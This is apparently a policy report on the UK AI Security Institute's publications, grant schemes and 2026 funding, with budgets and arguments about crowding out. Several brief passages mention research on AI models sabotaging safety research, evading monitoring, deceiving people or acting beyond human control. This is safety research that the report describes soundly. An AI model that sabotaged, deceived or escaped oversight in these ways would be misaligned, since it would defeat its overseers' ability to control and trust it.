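The AI Security Institute published no blog post mainly about chemistry and biology in 2025, but its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that year had more charts on them than on cyber. The report covers two years of tests up to October 2025. Of its 25 charts, five are on chemistry and biology, three on cyber, three on safeguards and two on loss of control. Judging by their numbering, another six are on societal impacts. The rest give an overview, deal with agents in general or compare open models with closed ones.

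Some of this chem-bio work must have taken a lot of effort. AISI had private sets of more than 280 questions each in chemistry and biology, and asked people with doctorates to answer them for comparison. It also ran a study in which people without scientific training had either an AI model or only the internet. The odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high in the group with AI. In further studies, novices attempted difficult laboratory procedures with a model's help, and AISI said it hoped to release more of those results later. It left the details of its high-risk tests out of the report to prevent misuse, and did not name some of the laboratory tasks.

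The number of charts is only a rough guide to emphasis. AISI describes the chem-bio results as a subset of its work, and a chart can summarise one survey or years of testing. The six charts on societal impacts include findings that over a third of people in Britain have used AI for emotional support and that agents able to transfer assets are becoming more common. Such findings take less work to produce than a laboratory study, so the six charts on societal impacts needn't represent more work than the five on chem-bio.

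Cyber has the opposite problem, because once AISI has built a set of tests, it can publish new results for every new model. At least five of the nine cyber posts in 2026 drew on its existing tests: evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3, a comparison of open and closed models, and an estimate of how fast cyber abilities are growing. AISI describes two kinds of test behind this work. Narrow tasks measure particular skills at four levels of difficulty, and cyber ranges are simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a long attack by itself.

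These tests can produce results quickly. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the British and American institutes published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) within about a week. The results are also easy to quote. In July, AISI said that recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap it measured through most of 2025 was larger, at six to ten months.

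The press readily reports such findings. On 1 December AISI published its tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The next day Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that the newer model had succeeded in all 12 runs. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary user could get the models to do.

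AISI's cyber posts clearly became more frequent, but the count doesn't show what share of the institute's work is on security. Secrecy makes that work look smaller than it is, repeated cyber tests make it look larger, and nobody outside the institute can tell which effect is stronger.

### Posts and effort

The amount of work behind each post varies widely. The persuasion study, which had tens of thousands of participants, counts as one item in the table, and so does the assessment of Kimi K3. The nine cyber posts don't represent nine separate projects, because several share the same tests. But a series of short posts may use a test suite that took years to build.

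The posts are more useful for showing when AISI began publishing on a subject. Its first post on criminal misuse appeared in July 2025, about five months after ministers announced the team, and its first on AI at work appeared in February 2026. The research behind each must have begun earlier.

A topic's absence from the publication list doesn't necessarily mean that AISI did no work on it. None of the 101 titles and summaries mentions bias, even though AISI tested models for bias in 2024 and reported the results. The ministers' decision in 2025 to drop bias as a focus could explain its absence only from that year on.

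A fall in the number of posts on a subject can be just as misleading. AISI's red team published seven posts in 2025, six of them on safeguards and model security. From January to 17 November 2026 it published six, five of them on loss of control, including whether models would sabotage safety research and whether companies' monitoring systems would catch them. AISI published another post on monitoring on 23 November. The anthrax test shows that AISI was still attacking chatbots' safeguards in May 2026, even though the blog alone makes the team seem to have largely replaced that work with research on loss of control.

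## The UK Systemic AI Safety Grants

The record of AISI's grants is clearer than its staff lists or blog posts, because the government published a budget and named the projects. The first scheme, the Systemic AI Safety Grants, paid outside researchers to study how hospitals, courts, workplaces and other parts of society could cope with the spread of AI. Many of these subjects are hard to measure, and few of AISI's own publications cover them.

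### From Seoul to the first awards

Michelle Donelan, then technology secretary, announced up to £8.5 million for the scheme at the Seoul summit on 22 May 2024. In the government's press release, *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds*, she said AISI now had systems for testing models, so the next phase of her plan had to be "about making AI safe across the whole of society". Her department said the grants would broaden the institute's remit. Shahar Avin, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, was to join AISI on secondment and lead the scheme with Christopher Summerfield, an AISI research director.

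Labour won a general election that July and opened the scheme on 15 October, giving applicants six weeks to apply. The new ministers kept the total at £8.5 million and, as Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* noted, gave more detail about the scheme's aims and timing. Two public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, ran the peer review, but AISI made the final decision.

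More than 300 teams applied, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. Over 150 outside reviewers cut the list to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and AISI chose 20, less than 7% of the applicants. Funding 300 applicants at the maximum of £200,000 each would have cost £60 million, as much as AISI's whole planned budget for 2026/27. The other 62 shortlisted proposals would have cost at most £12.4 million. A lack of willing researchers therefore can't explain why the scheme was small, though some of the rejected proposals may have been weak.

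The 20 chosen projects are weak evidence of the institute's priorities after its change of name because, if officials kept to their timetable, they picked the projects before the change. The official listing, the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants*, gave mid-January 2025 as the date for final decisions and 5 February as the start of the grants. The institute changed its name on 14 February and announced the winners in April.

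### The terms

Each grant was worth up to £200,000 over 12 months. In October 2024 the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* put the first phase at £4 million, enough for 20 grants at the maximum. That is about 6% of AISI's £66 million core budget for 2025/26, although the government did not say whether the grants came out of that budget.

Universities, companies, charities and public bodies could apply, provided the project leader worked in the UK. Up to 30% of a grant could go to partners abroad. Researchers kept the rights to their work, but had to make reasonable efforts to share it and release any software under an open-source licence. They also had to report progress every quarter and cover any cost overrun themselves.

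AISI ruled out extensions, except where equality law required one. These terms suited quick studies of social risks better than slow ones. Researchers can interview hospital staff, build a prototype or collect case studies in a year, but they need longer to observe an operator's skills fading after a machine takes over part of the work, or to follow workers who lose their jobs.

### What counted as systemic

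*Systemic AI Safety Grants*, the AI Safety Institute's questions and answers for applicants, contrasted systemic AI safety with model safety, which means testing and improving the models themselves. A proposal could describe how a part of society is vulnerable to advanced AI, produce data needed to deal with the problem, or test a remedy.

The AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* uses misinformation to illustrate what the grants covered. Finding ways for people to recognise trustworthy material, even when AI output is often unreliable, was in scope, but training a model to make fewer false statements was not. AISI also asked for work on the next two to five years and was less interested in highly advanced abilities that may take much longer to arrive. Together, these conditions excluded most alignment research.

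The grants were open to security projects. The AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* explains that an evaluation can show how well a model supports cyber attacks, while systemic research asks how vulnerable critical infrastructure is to those attacks and how to protect it. AISI's suggested topics included automated detection of cyber threats and tools to screen orders for synthetic DNA, as well as retraining for workers, changes to teaching, insurance against AI failures and the reliability of evidence in court. "Systemic" thus describes where a researcher intervenes. A project to protect the power grid from AI-assisted hackers would have counted as both systemic safety and cyber security, so the £4 million should not all be treated as money for risks outside security.

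### The 20 awards by subject

The table counts each project once, in a category based on its title and AISI's brief description of the awards. Projects that name a sector go under that sector, and the others go under the problem they address.

| Subject | Awards | What the projects are about |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and hazardous industry | 3 | Telecom networks; self-driving vehicles; high-hazard sites |
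| AI agents and decisions | 3 | Two on how agents cooperate or compete; one on how AI should make hard choices |
| Courts and public services | 2 | AI agents in judicial decisions; AI in the public sector |
| Work and skills | 2 | Training people to work with robots and other machines; helping workplaces counter AI risks |
| Misinformation | 2 | False information during security incidents; AI agents that check information |
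| Privacy | 2 | Wearable devices; models that work out where a photo was taken |
| Security of AI systems | 2 | Agents that operate computers; confidential use of AI models |
| Finance | 1 | Investment strategies |
| Health | 1 | Oversight of language models in clinics |
| Learning from incidents | 1 | Ways to investigate AI failures |
| Unclear from the title | 1 | "Resilience and accountability" in AI |

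No subject dominates, and other rules for grouping the projects would change the rows only a little. AISI's own summary has seven groups. It puts work on local government with the protection of workers, and work on telecom networks with the security of AI infrastructure. Even if the telecom project is moved to that group, only three of the 20 projects are mainly about making AI systems secure. Universities lead 17 projects, and the Alan Turing Institute, the Health and Safety Executive and the company Newton's Tree lead the others.

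None of the 20 award titles mentions biological or chemical weapons, bias or unemployment, although AISI's suggested topics touched on all of these except chemical weapons. The two projects on work concern skills and safe practice, and AISI's summary mentions training union workers about AI risks. Neither title suggests a study of whether AI will replace workers. With so few awards, these gaps could come from chance or from the mix of applicants, and AISI has not published a list of the rejected proposals.

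One award may fall outside the scope. AISI describes research on AI decisions, which matches the University of Oxford's *AI and Hard Choices* project, as aiming to improve decision theory so that AI systems make "safer and more aligned choices". That sounds like changing the systems themselves, which the rules excluded. On a strict reading, it could count as an alignment grant, leaving 19 systemic projects.

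### Results from the projects

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, studied how AI-made falsehoods spread after terrorist attacks and during riots and wars. Stockwell (2025) confirmed that the project was part of AISI's scheme in *Meta Oversight Board*, a submission to the body that reviews Meta's decisions about content. The team's February 2026 report, *Adding Fuel to the Fire*, found that AI-driven information threats had accompanied at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and December 2025, according to Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*.

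*Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026) breaks the process into three stages. People first use AI to make false or inflammatory material. Automated news sites and fake accounts then spread it. Finally, chatbots repeat it to users who ask what is happening.

The riots that followed the murder of three girls in Southport in 2024 illustrate the first two stages. People shared AI-generated songs that urged listeners to "hunt down" groups they linked to the attacker, and a website called Channel3Now published a false name for the suspect. The researchers traced the site to a service that advertises AI-written content as a source of passive income, according to The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news*. The third stage appeared in other crises, such as the brief conflict between India and Pakistan in 2025, when the chatbot Grok misidentified old footage from an airport in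 Sudan as an Indian missile strike on a Pakistani airbase.

The team's advice was mostly for people other than model developers, in line with the scheme's rules. It asked the communications regulator Ofcom to examine the advertising income that rewards such websites, and asked the government to give schools, universities and the public guidance on checking facts. It also wanted chatbots to warn users that their answers are unreliable while an incident is unfolding. Horton (2026), in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, reports that the team believes the government's existing crisis plans can't cope with the speed and scale of the problem.

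These case studies show how AI can contribute to a crisis, but not how much violence it adds. A list of crises involving AI-made falsehoods doesn't show how often such falsehoods circulate without causing trouble, and a high view count doesn't prove that anyone believed what they saw. In Southport, a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the lack of official facts about the suspect allowed misinformation to grow. Rumours might have filled that gap without AI. Researchers can't experiment on real riots to settle the question, so a funder that required results as precise as those of a cyber test would probably never have paid for this project. The project is still clearly linked to security, since its title refers to "security incidents" and "public disorder".

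Scientists at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, joined with Emlyn Square to study the safe use of AI in high-hazard environments. HSE's list of completed work now includes AISI-supported research on how AI affects safety at sites where a major accident could happen. In 2026/27, HSE plans to investigate whether people in such industries perform worse when they hand some of their thinking to AI. HSE does not say that AISI is paying for the new study. If the first project helped prompt it, AISI's small grant has led a regulator to spend its own resources on a risk that develops slowly and is hard to measure.

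Two other projects concerned problems that cross many sectors. Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham set out to develop ways of investigating AI incidents and learning from them. His project addresses one of AISI's suggested topics, which was how people who spot a risk can get the information to those able to act on it. A team from Southampton, University College London and Queensland University of Technology looked at AI models that can infer where somebody took a photograph. The team wanted to assess the privacy risk and find ways to stop people using such models to locate individuals.

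### What happened to the second phase

Officials told researchers from the start to expect larger grants later. The UK government's *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), the first guidance on the scheme, promised around 20 exploratory grants and then an invitation to bid for "more substantial proposals". In October 2024 ministers said the rest of the £8.5 million would be available "in due course as further phases are launched". AISI told applicants it would judge the first phase partly by its success in "identifying promising directions for larger grants in Phase 2".

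None of this committed the government to spending the money. Donelan had offered "up to" £8.5 million and said the best projects "could" receive more. AISI never gave a date or a separate budget for the second phase.

References to a second phase stop after the awards. When the AI Security Institute (AISI) named the 20 winners, it described only what they would do over the next 12 months. In mid-2025 its *Grants* page listed the application window as closed and gave no date for another. In April 2026 its list of awards still had only the original 20 projects. There appears to be no official announcement of a second call, further awards or a decision to cancel them.

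*UK Government Launches £8.5 Million Grants Program to Boost AI Safety Research* (Werner, 2024), a post on the website of the auditing company BABL AI, contradicts this. According to an update dated September 2025, the technology department confirmed another £4–4.5 million that July and would invite proposals in October. No official source seems to support this claim. The update also mentions projects that American researchers helped to lead, but AISI's list contains no American organisation.

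The twenty grants, each worth no more than £200,000, total at most £4 million, or 47% of the £8.5 million. The exact total is not public because AISI's list doesn't give award sizes. Before any running costs, the remaining £4.5 million would have paid for 22 more grants of £200,000.

### A pilot or a lapse

AISI always described the first grants as exploratory, which supports the view that the scheme was a pilot. It wanted to "crowdsource ideas" and find research groups it knew little about, and neither aim required a second round. AISI also began its own work on societal resilience in 2025, and managers may have decided that their staff could develop the best ideas further. The timing is also consistent with a pilot. The projects were due to finish in the first half of 2026, so AISI could not have judged all their results much before the government decided in July to disband its parent department.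 That upheaval may have delayed a second phase, or in-house research may have made one unnecessary.

The case that ministers let the scheme lapse rests on what they did in the meantime. The government opened the Challenge Fund, a new grant scheme, on 5 March 2025, before AISI had announced the systemic awards. In a press release, it linked the fund to the institute's "renewed security focus". Much larger grants for alignment followed. Donelan, who had made society-wide safety the next phase of her plan, had left office, and her successor, Kyle, was emphasising the institute's security work. In those conditions, officials could let the second phase lapse without cancelling it, by no longer mentioning it.

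Neither account fits every fact. Labour ministers repeated the £8.5 million figure in October 2024, so the change of government alone did not end the plan. AISI's description of the Challenge Fund also mentions failures of AI in financial markets, healthcare and energy grids, so some systemic research may have continued under another name. But a pilot normally ends with a decision about what to do next, and AISI has announced none. Most likely, the scheme began as a real pilot and the institute's priorities changed before it could grow.

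The unfulfilled plan is unusually useful evidence about crowding out because it indicates what ministers once intended to spend on a category. AISI funded research on social risks that are hard to measure, but in small, one-off sums, and about £4.5 million of the planned total has no visible outcome. Showing that this shortfall was crowding out would also require evidence that officials held the money back because security or alignment work had grown.

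The government probably has at least some of the missing figures, because AISI's terms required every team to submit a report and a breakdown of its spending at the end of the grant. A freedom of information request could therefore show what the 20 projects cost. The reasons for the silence about a second phase are more likely to be in advice to ministers, which officials can withhold more easily.

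## The Challenge Fund and the Alignment Project

After the systemic grants, the AI Security Institute (AISI) set up two more schemes for outside researchers. The £5 million Challenge Fund opened in March 2025 with an emphasis on security. The Alignment Project followed in July with three times as much money, part of it from companies, charities and the Canadian government.

### The Challenge Fund

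The AI Security Institute offered universities and non-profit organisations anywhere in the world between £50,000 and £200,000 per project. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* lists the fund's four priorities as safeguards against misuse, control, alignment, and the resilience of systems and infrastructure. Societal resilience therefore kept a smaller place in AISI's funding. An even split among the four priorities would have given it £1.25 million, less than a third of the £4 million available for the first systemic grants.

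In its first three months the fund attracted more than a hundred applications. AISI then changed some of the terms in response to complaints. It had intended to pay researchers only when they finished, which is difficult for small organisations, but switched to monthly payments for work already done. It also revised the fund's priorities to match its new research agenda.

It is unclear which projects, if any, the Challenge Fund supported. In the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, ministers promised to announce successful projects within 12 weeks. The notice on Contracts Finder (2025), the government's procurement website, lists a closing date of 1 August 2025 and was last edited in October, but it names no winners. AISI announced the winners of its other two schemes on its blog, but had published no such post about the Challenge Fund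 by 17 November 2026. Without a list of awards, nobody outside government can work out how much of the £5 million went to each priority, or whether AISI spent it at all.

AISI may have moved some of the money into the Alignment Project, which opened two days before the Challenge Fund closed. The new scheme covered only control and alignment, two of the Challenge Fund's four priorities. *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), AISI's guide for applicants, also encouraged people rejected by the Challenge Fund to apply. If AISI did move the money, funding meant partly for resilience went to alignment instead, which would be a clear case of crowding out. But there appears to be no official statement that it did.

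### How the Alignment Project chose its projects

The Alignment Project funds research on two questions set out in AISI's *Our priority research areas*. The first, the problem of control, is how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them. The second is how to design systems that don't attempt them. AISI divided its list of suggested topics by academic discipline so that an economist or cognitive scientist with no background in AI safety could quickly find relevant problems. When it introduced the topics on the forum LessWrong, AISI wrote that it had "deliberately focused on areas that we think the AI safety community currently underrates".

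Applicants sent in a short outline by 10 September 2025. AISI assigned each shortlisted team one of its researchers as a "research sponsor", who spent several weeks helping to improve the plan and budget. An assessment panel that excluded these sponsors then reviewed the full proposals for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to do the work. A proposal had to pass all five criteria, and a selection board made the final decision.

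AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, a success rate of at most 7.5%, which is close to the rate for the systemic grants. The winners come from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

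### Whether £27 million was spent or only available

The Alignment Project began with just over £15 million, and new partners added £12 million in February 2026. Official accounts differ on whether the resulting £27 million is the size of the fund or the value of the first 60 awards. In August 2026 the scheme's website, AISI's *The Alignment Project*, said the first round had awarded over £27 million to over 60 projects.

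Earlier statements suggest that the first round did not use all of the £27 million. When AISI announced the awards, it described £27 million as the "total funding available". In March 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the consortium was distributing "up to £27m", having earlier said "up to £15m". Ministers also promised a second round when they announced the £27 million, which would make little sense if the first had used it all, unless they expected more donations.

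The figure is therefore best treated as the size of the fund, and as an upper limit on the first round. The later wording may be loose, or AISI may have made further awards after February. The average grant size is consistent with either total, because 60 grants would average £450,000 if they were worth £27 million and £250,000 if they were worth £15 million, and both averages are well within the advertised range of £50,000 to £1 million.

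### Cash, computing and investment

The £27 million probably excludes most of the scheme's in-kind support. In the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, ministers said that Amazon Web Services (AWS) would give up to £5 million in computing credits. Davidson's *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (2025) lists these credits on top of the original £15 million. AISI likewise told applicants that it had £15 million for projects, and separately mentioned a "substantial compute budget" with AWS and other providers. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* names Anthropic as another source of computing.

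The Government of Canada (2025) put the original sum at £15.9 million and named AWS among the investors, so the sum may include AWS credits. If it included all of them, only about £11 million was available in cash at the launch.

AISI also offered companies a route to venture capital, which private investors provide in exchange for part of the business, not as a grant. The announcements give no total for this money. AISI's own in-kind contribution is staff time. Its researchers advised 101 shortlisted teams in the autumn of 2025, and according to its guide, sponsors would typically hold monthly calls with the winners. With 60 projects, that could mean 60 calls a month for an institute with just over 100 technical staff.

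### Who pays

Only two funders' contributions are public. OpenAI gave £5.6 million and Canada promised up to C$1 million, about £0.5 million at the exchange rate in the Canadian announcement. The table divides the remaining money by when each funder joined, on the assumption that the £12 million added in February 2026 came entirely from new funders.

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | £5.6m |
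| Others who joined in February 2026: Microsoft, Australia's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy | £6.4m |
| Canada | £0.5m |
| Other founding partners: AISI, UK Research and Innovation, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund | £14.5m |
| Total | £27m |

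The British public bodies are all in the last group of funders. If they supplied the whole £14.5 million, their share of the fund was 54%. It was probably less, because the private founding partners presumably gave some cash too. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, said at the launch that the coalition planned to spend up to $20 million, but gave no figure for itself. If the public bodies supplied half to three-quarters of the £14.5 million, they contributed about £7–11 million, or 27–40% of the fund. This estimate is a guess, and would be too low if they gave more in February.

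Some partners attached conditions to their funding. Davidson reports that Canada reserved its money for Canadian research. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes the four projects chosen, each of which receives C$165,000 (about £90,000) for one year. They cost C$660,000 in total, which leaves enough of the $1M to extend two of them for a second year.

### What the researchers study

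AISI named mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the winners' fields, but did not say how many projects belong to each. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* adds computational complexity, game theory, information theory and cryptography. The seven examples in the table are the four Canadian projects and three that AISI chose to show the range of the awards.

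| Field | Lead | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| AI system design | LawZero | Build a model that judges the reliability of information and reasons openly |
| Economics | Dirk Bergemann, Yale, and Stephen Morris, MIT | Design rules and incentives for AI systems in use |
| Game theory | Zhijing Jin, Toronto | Prove limits on bad behaviour when several AI agents work together |
| Physics | Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, Stanford | Make the results of training more predictable |
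| Physics | Yonatan Kahn, Toronto | Use simulated particle physics data to study how models learn |
| Statistics | Linglong Kong, Alberta | Find out whether corrective training can be trusted to remove bad behaviour |
| Statistics | Bei Jiang, Alberta | Estimate very low failure rates |

All seven projects fall mainly under loss of control, though several could have other uses. For instance, better estimates of rare failures would also help a company check its safeguards against misuse.

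LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. It tracks where information on the web came from and how far to trust it, so that the model can separate facts from opinions. One part of the system proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language, which should let people follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to pursue as few goals of its own as possible, hoping this will make it less likely to deceive people.

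Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, which guides its research priorities. The rules required officials to consider conflicts of interest throughout the assessment, and the selection board made the funding decisions.

Bergemann and Morris are applying mechanism design, the part of economics that studies how rules shape the behaviour of people with their own aims and private information. They are modelling how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time. They are also studying "memory design", in which a developer influences an AI system's behaviour by deciding what it remembers. This may be a new kind of influence, since an employer can't make a worker forget a conversation.

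Silverstein and Ganguli are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's weights during training. Many sets of weights can perform well on the training data, and it is hard to predict which set an ordinary optimiser will find. They are testing an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent, whose results should follow a known probability distribution. If this works in large models, developers might be able to steer training towards weights that make the model behave well.

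Jiang's project deals with failures too rare for ordinary testing to reveal. Suppose a model fails with probability *p* each time somebody uses it. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in a million uses, a tester would need about three million tests without a failure. At that rate, a widely used chatbot could still fail many times a day. Jiang plans to apply rare-event statistical methods that AI testers seldom use.

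### The missing second round

In February 2026, ministers and AISI said a second round would open in the summer. AISI repeated this on its priority research areas page in March, but by August it had replaced that statement with a notice that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". AISI gave no reason in the notice, but said it expected to run other academic grant programmes. By 17 November, AISI had not announced a second round on its blog.

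The government's decision in July to disband AISI's parent department may have contributed to the delay, and may also have contributed to the delay in the systemic grants. Alternatively, the first round may have used more of the fund than officials expected, which would fit the August claim that AISI and its partners had already awarded over £27 million.

The second round of alignment grants was cancelled while alignment was plainly still in favour. The promised second phase of the systemic grants also never appeared, but the alignment cancellation makes this weaker evidence that ministers had lost interest in social risks. AISI may find it difficult to run successive grant rounds on any subject.

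### Comparison with the systemic grants

| | Systemic AI Safety Grants | Challenge Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
| Announced total | £8.5m | £5m | £15m, later £27m |
| Grant size | Up to £200,000 | £50,000–£200,000 | £50,000–£1m |
| Applications | Over 300 | Over 100 in three months | Over 800 |
| Shortlisted | 82 | Not announced | 101 |
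| Projects announced | 20 | None | 60 |
| Maximum total of awards | £4m | Unknown | About £27m |
| Maximum average award | £200,000 | Unknown | About £450,000 |
| Recommended or fixed length | 12 months | Not announced | 6–24 months, or 4–6 months if AISI pays directly |

The Alignment Project funded three times as many projects as the systemic scheme. If it awarded the whole £27 million, its total was almost seven times the systemic scheme's, and its average grant was more than twice as large.

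That comparison exaggerates the difference in what the British public paid. On the estimate above, British public bodies put £7–11 million into alignment, about two to three times the maximum cost of the systemic grants. Other funders account for the rest of the gap. Even the larger figure is small compared with some related programmes. Transformer notes that ARIA is spending £59 million on its own Safeguarded AI programme. It also calculates that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in 2024.

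AISI recommended a shorter duration for projects it funded directly than for the systemic grants, probably because officials wanted to spend the money before the government's financial year ended in March. Partners could fund studies of up to two years, so part of alignment researchers' advantage over systemic researchers came from having funders outside government.

### Alignment and the streetlight effect

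Ease of measurement does not explain why alignment received funding, or why ministers dropped bias even though it was easy to measure. A cyber team can count how many simulated networks a model breaks into, but nobody has a comparable test of whether a model will remain honest once it is more capable than the people overseeing it. A model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere. AISI also asked for theoretical work that may take years to produce a usable method.

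A modified version of the streetlight story fits better. Alignment researchers may not be able to measure their final goal, but they can promise a proof, a training method or an experiment that other specialists can judge. A study of how AI changes a profession offers fewer such milestones. Even so, AISI had accepted 20 systemic projects under similar time limits, and it welcomed non-technical proposals on governance and policy in its guide for the Alignment Project, as long as they were about alignment. That requirement ruled out most social research before anyone judged how measurable it was.

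A simpler explanation is the severity of the risk. In July 2025 Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" and warned that highly capable systems could act beyond human control. Ministers also had an economic motive. They argued that alignment would increase trust in AI, which would lead more businesses and public services to adopt it.

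The growth of the Alignment Project is not evidence that alignment crowded out social research. OpenAI gave its £5.6 million specifically to the Alignment Project, and there is no sign that it would otherwise have paid for research on courts or jobs. AISI had also stopped mentioning a second phase of systemic grants by April 2025, ten months before OpenAI and Microsoft joined, so their money can't have been the reason.

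British public money and staff time are more plausible sources of crowding out. The British contribution, estimated at £7–11 million, is larger than the £4.5 million left over from the systemic scheme's original budget, so officials could in principle have paid for the second phase by shrinking the Alignment Project. It is not known whether they considered this. AISI's researchers also had less time to run other schemes while advising alignment teams.

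Partners can influence public spending even when their own money is additional. A minister who puts £1 into alignment can announce a fund worth £2 or £3, whereas £1 for research on public services may attract no partner money. Over several years, this could draw public money towards subjects that interest wealthy companies and donors. The AI Safety Fund, run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, is one example of those interests. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes more than $5 million in grants after calls for research on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. Only the last is close to a social risk, and none of the calls was about jobs. But companies also take an interest in subjects other than security. AISI's partnership with Microsoft, announced in May 2026, includes research on societal resilience.

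### The argument over company money

Company funding pays for more research. OpenAI's £5.6 million would cover 12 projects at the maximum average of £450,000, and is more than AISI could have spent on all 20 systemic grants. Cloud credits let academics run experiments that their universities could not afford. There is also a case for making companies help pay for research on the risks they create.

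OpenAI argues that outsiders should do some of this research because they will test assumptions that differ from those of AI companies. Its own alignment staff concentrate on methods that need a lot of computing power and access to its most advanced models. If those methods fail on future systems, the field will need ideas that did not come from the same few laboratories. On this view, a government institute is a good intermediary because it can choose projects that a company would not.

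OpenAI says its grant doesn't influence how AISI selects projects and only increases the number of approved proposals that can receive funding. Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit, helps administer the grant. These arrangements offer some protection against a company favouring its allies or blocking an unwelcome study.

The scheme's general rules offer less protection. AISI warned applicants that some funders might apply their own extra scoring, and that restrictions on publication would depend on the source of the money and the type of project. It issued this guidance six months before OpenAI joined and did not name the funders, so the guidance doesn't contradict OpenAI's account. But a researcher could not tell from these rules alone whether a company would have a say in making the award or publishing the results.

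Researchers keep the rights to their discoveries but give the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence, which it can pass on to others. This could help a useful safety method reach every developer quickly, but it could also give companies cheap access to research that improves their products, partly at public expense.

A company can affect what researchers study by choosing which funds to support, without interfering with individual awards. Alignment research is useful to a developer because an unreliable model is harder to sell, while research on job losses or the market power of AI companies could lead to new taxes or rules. If companies fund only alignment research, the overall range of research will be tilted towards their interests, even if each scheme selects projects fairly.

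There is also a risk to AISI's independence. It tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. OpenAI now supplies about 21% of the Alignment Project's money, and one of its board members, Zico Kolter, was already on the project's advisory board. An institute might hesitate to criticise a donor that it hopes will give again. In *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026), whose headline refers to "questions over digital sovereignty", the trade publication Capacity linked the new money to a wider concern about dependence on foreign technology companies.

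AISI's publications since February 2026 show no obvious sign of such hesitation. It published embarrassing results about its funders in its posts about the simulated attacks by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the attempted attack by Anthropic's Mythos 5, although outsiders can't see what it decides not to publish.

On the available evidence, companies' influence over which subjects are researched is a more serious concern than interference with AISI's tests or awards. The government could reduce that influence by asking companies to pay into a general research fund and letting AISI divide the money among risks. Companies might give less on those terms, and the difference would show how much of their support depends on the subject. An easier first step would be to publish how much each partner contributed and which projects its money paid for.

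## The UK's October 2026 AI funding package

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced around £600 million for AI, more than 20 times the size of the Alignment Project. John Healey, the Chancellor (finance minister), included the money in his first Budget four days later and added two more security programmes. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) describes the package as largely a defence against health and security threats from AI. About two-thirds of the £600 million fits that description, and most of the rest supports British technology companies.

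### The sums by risk category

The table shows the public money aimed at particular risks. The figures for 24 October come from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reported the two additions on Budget day.

| Risk category | Programme | Amount | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological threats | AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m | 24 October |
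| Biological threats | Surveillance and medical countermeasures | £65m | 24 October |
| Cyber attack | National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability (NERV) Centre | £70m | 24 October |
| Cyber attack | National Cyber Shield | £60m | 24 October |
| Cyber attack | Security of hospitals, schools, councils and other public services | £24m | 28 October |
| Loss of control | National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | 28 October |
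| Several risks | AI Security Institute (AISI) | £120m | 24 October |
| Harm to jobs | Research on how AI will change jobs and industry | £10m a year | 24 October |

Excluding the research on jobs, these lines total £479 million. Biological threats account for 34% of that, cyber attack for 32%, AISI for 25% and the new unit for AI agents for 8%. The National Cyber Security Centre will also get a new AI centre in Manchester to train government specialists, but Reuters notes that ministers did not specify how much funding it would receive.

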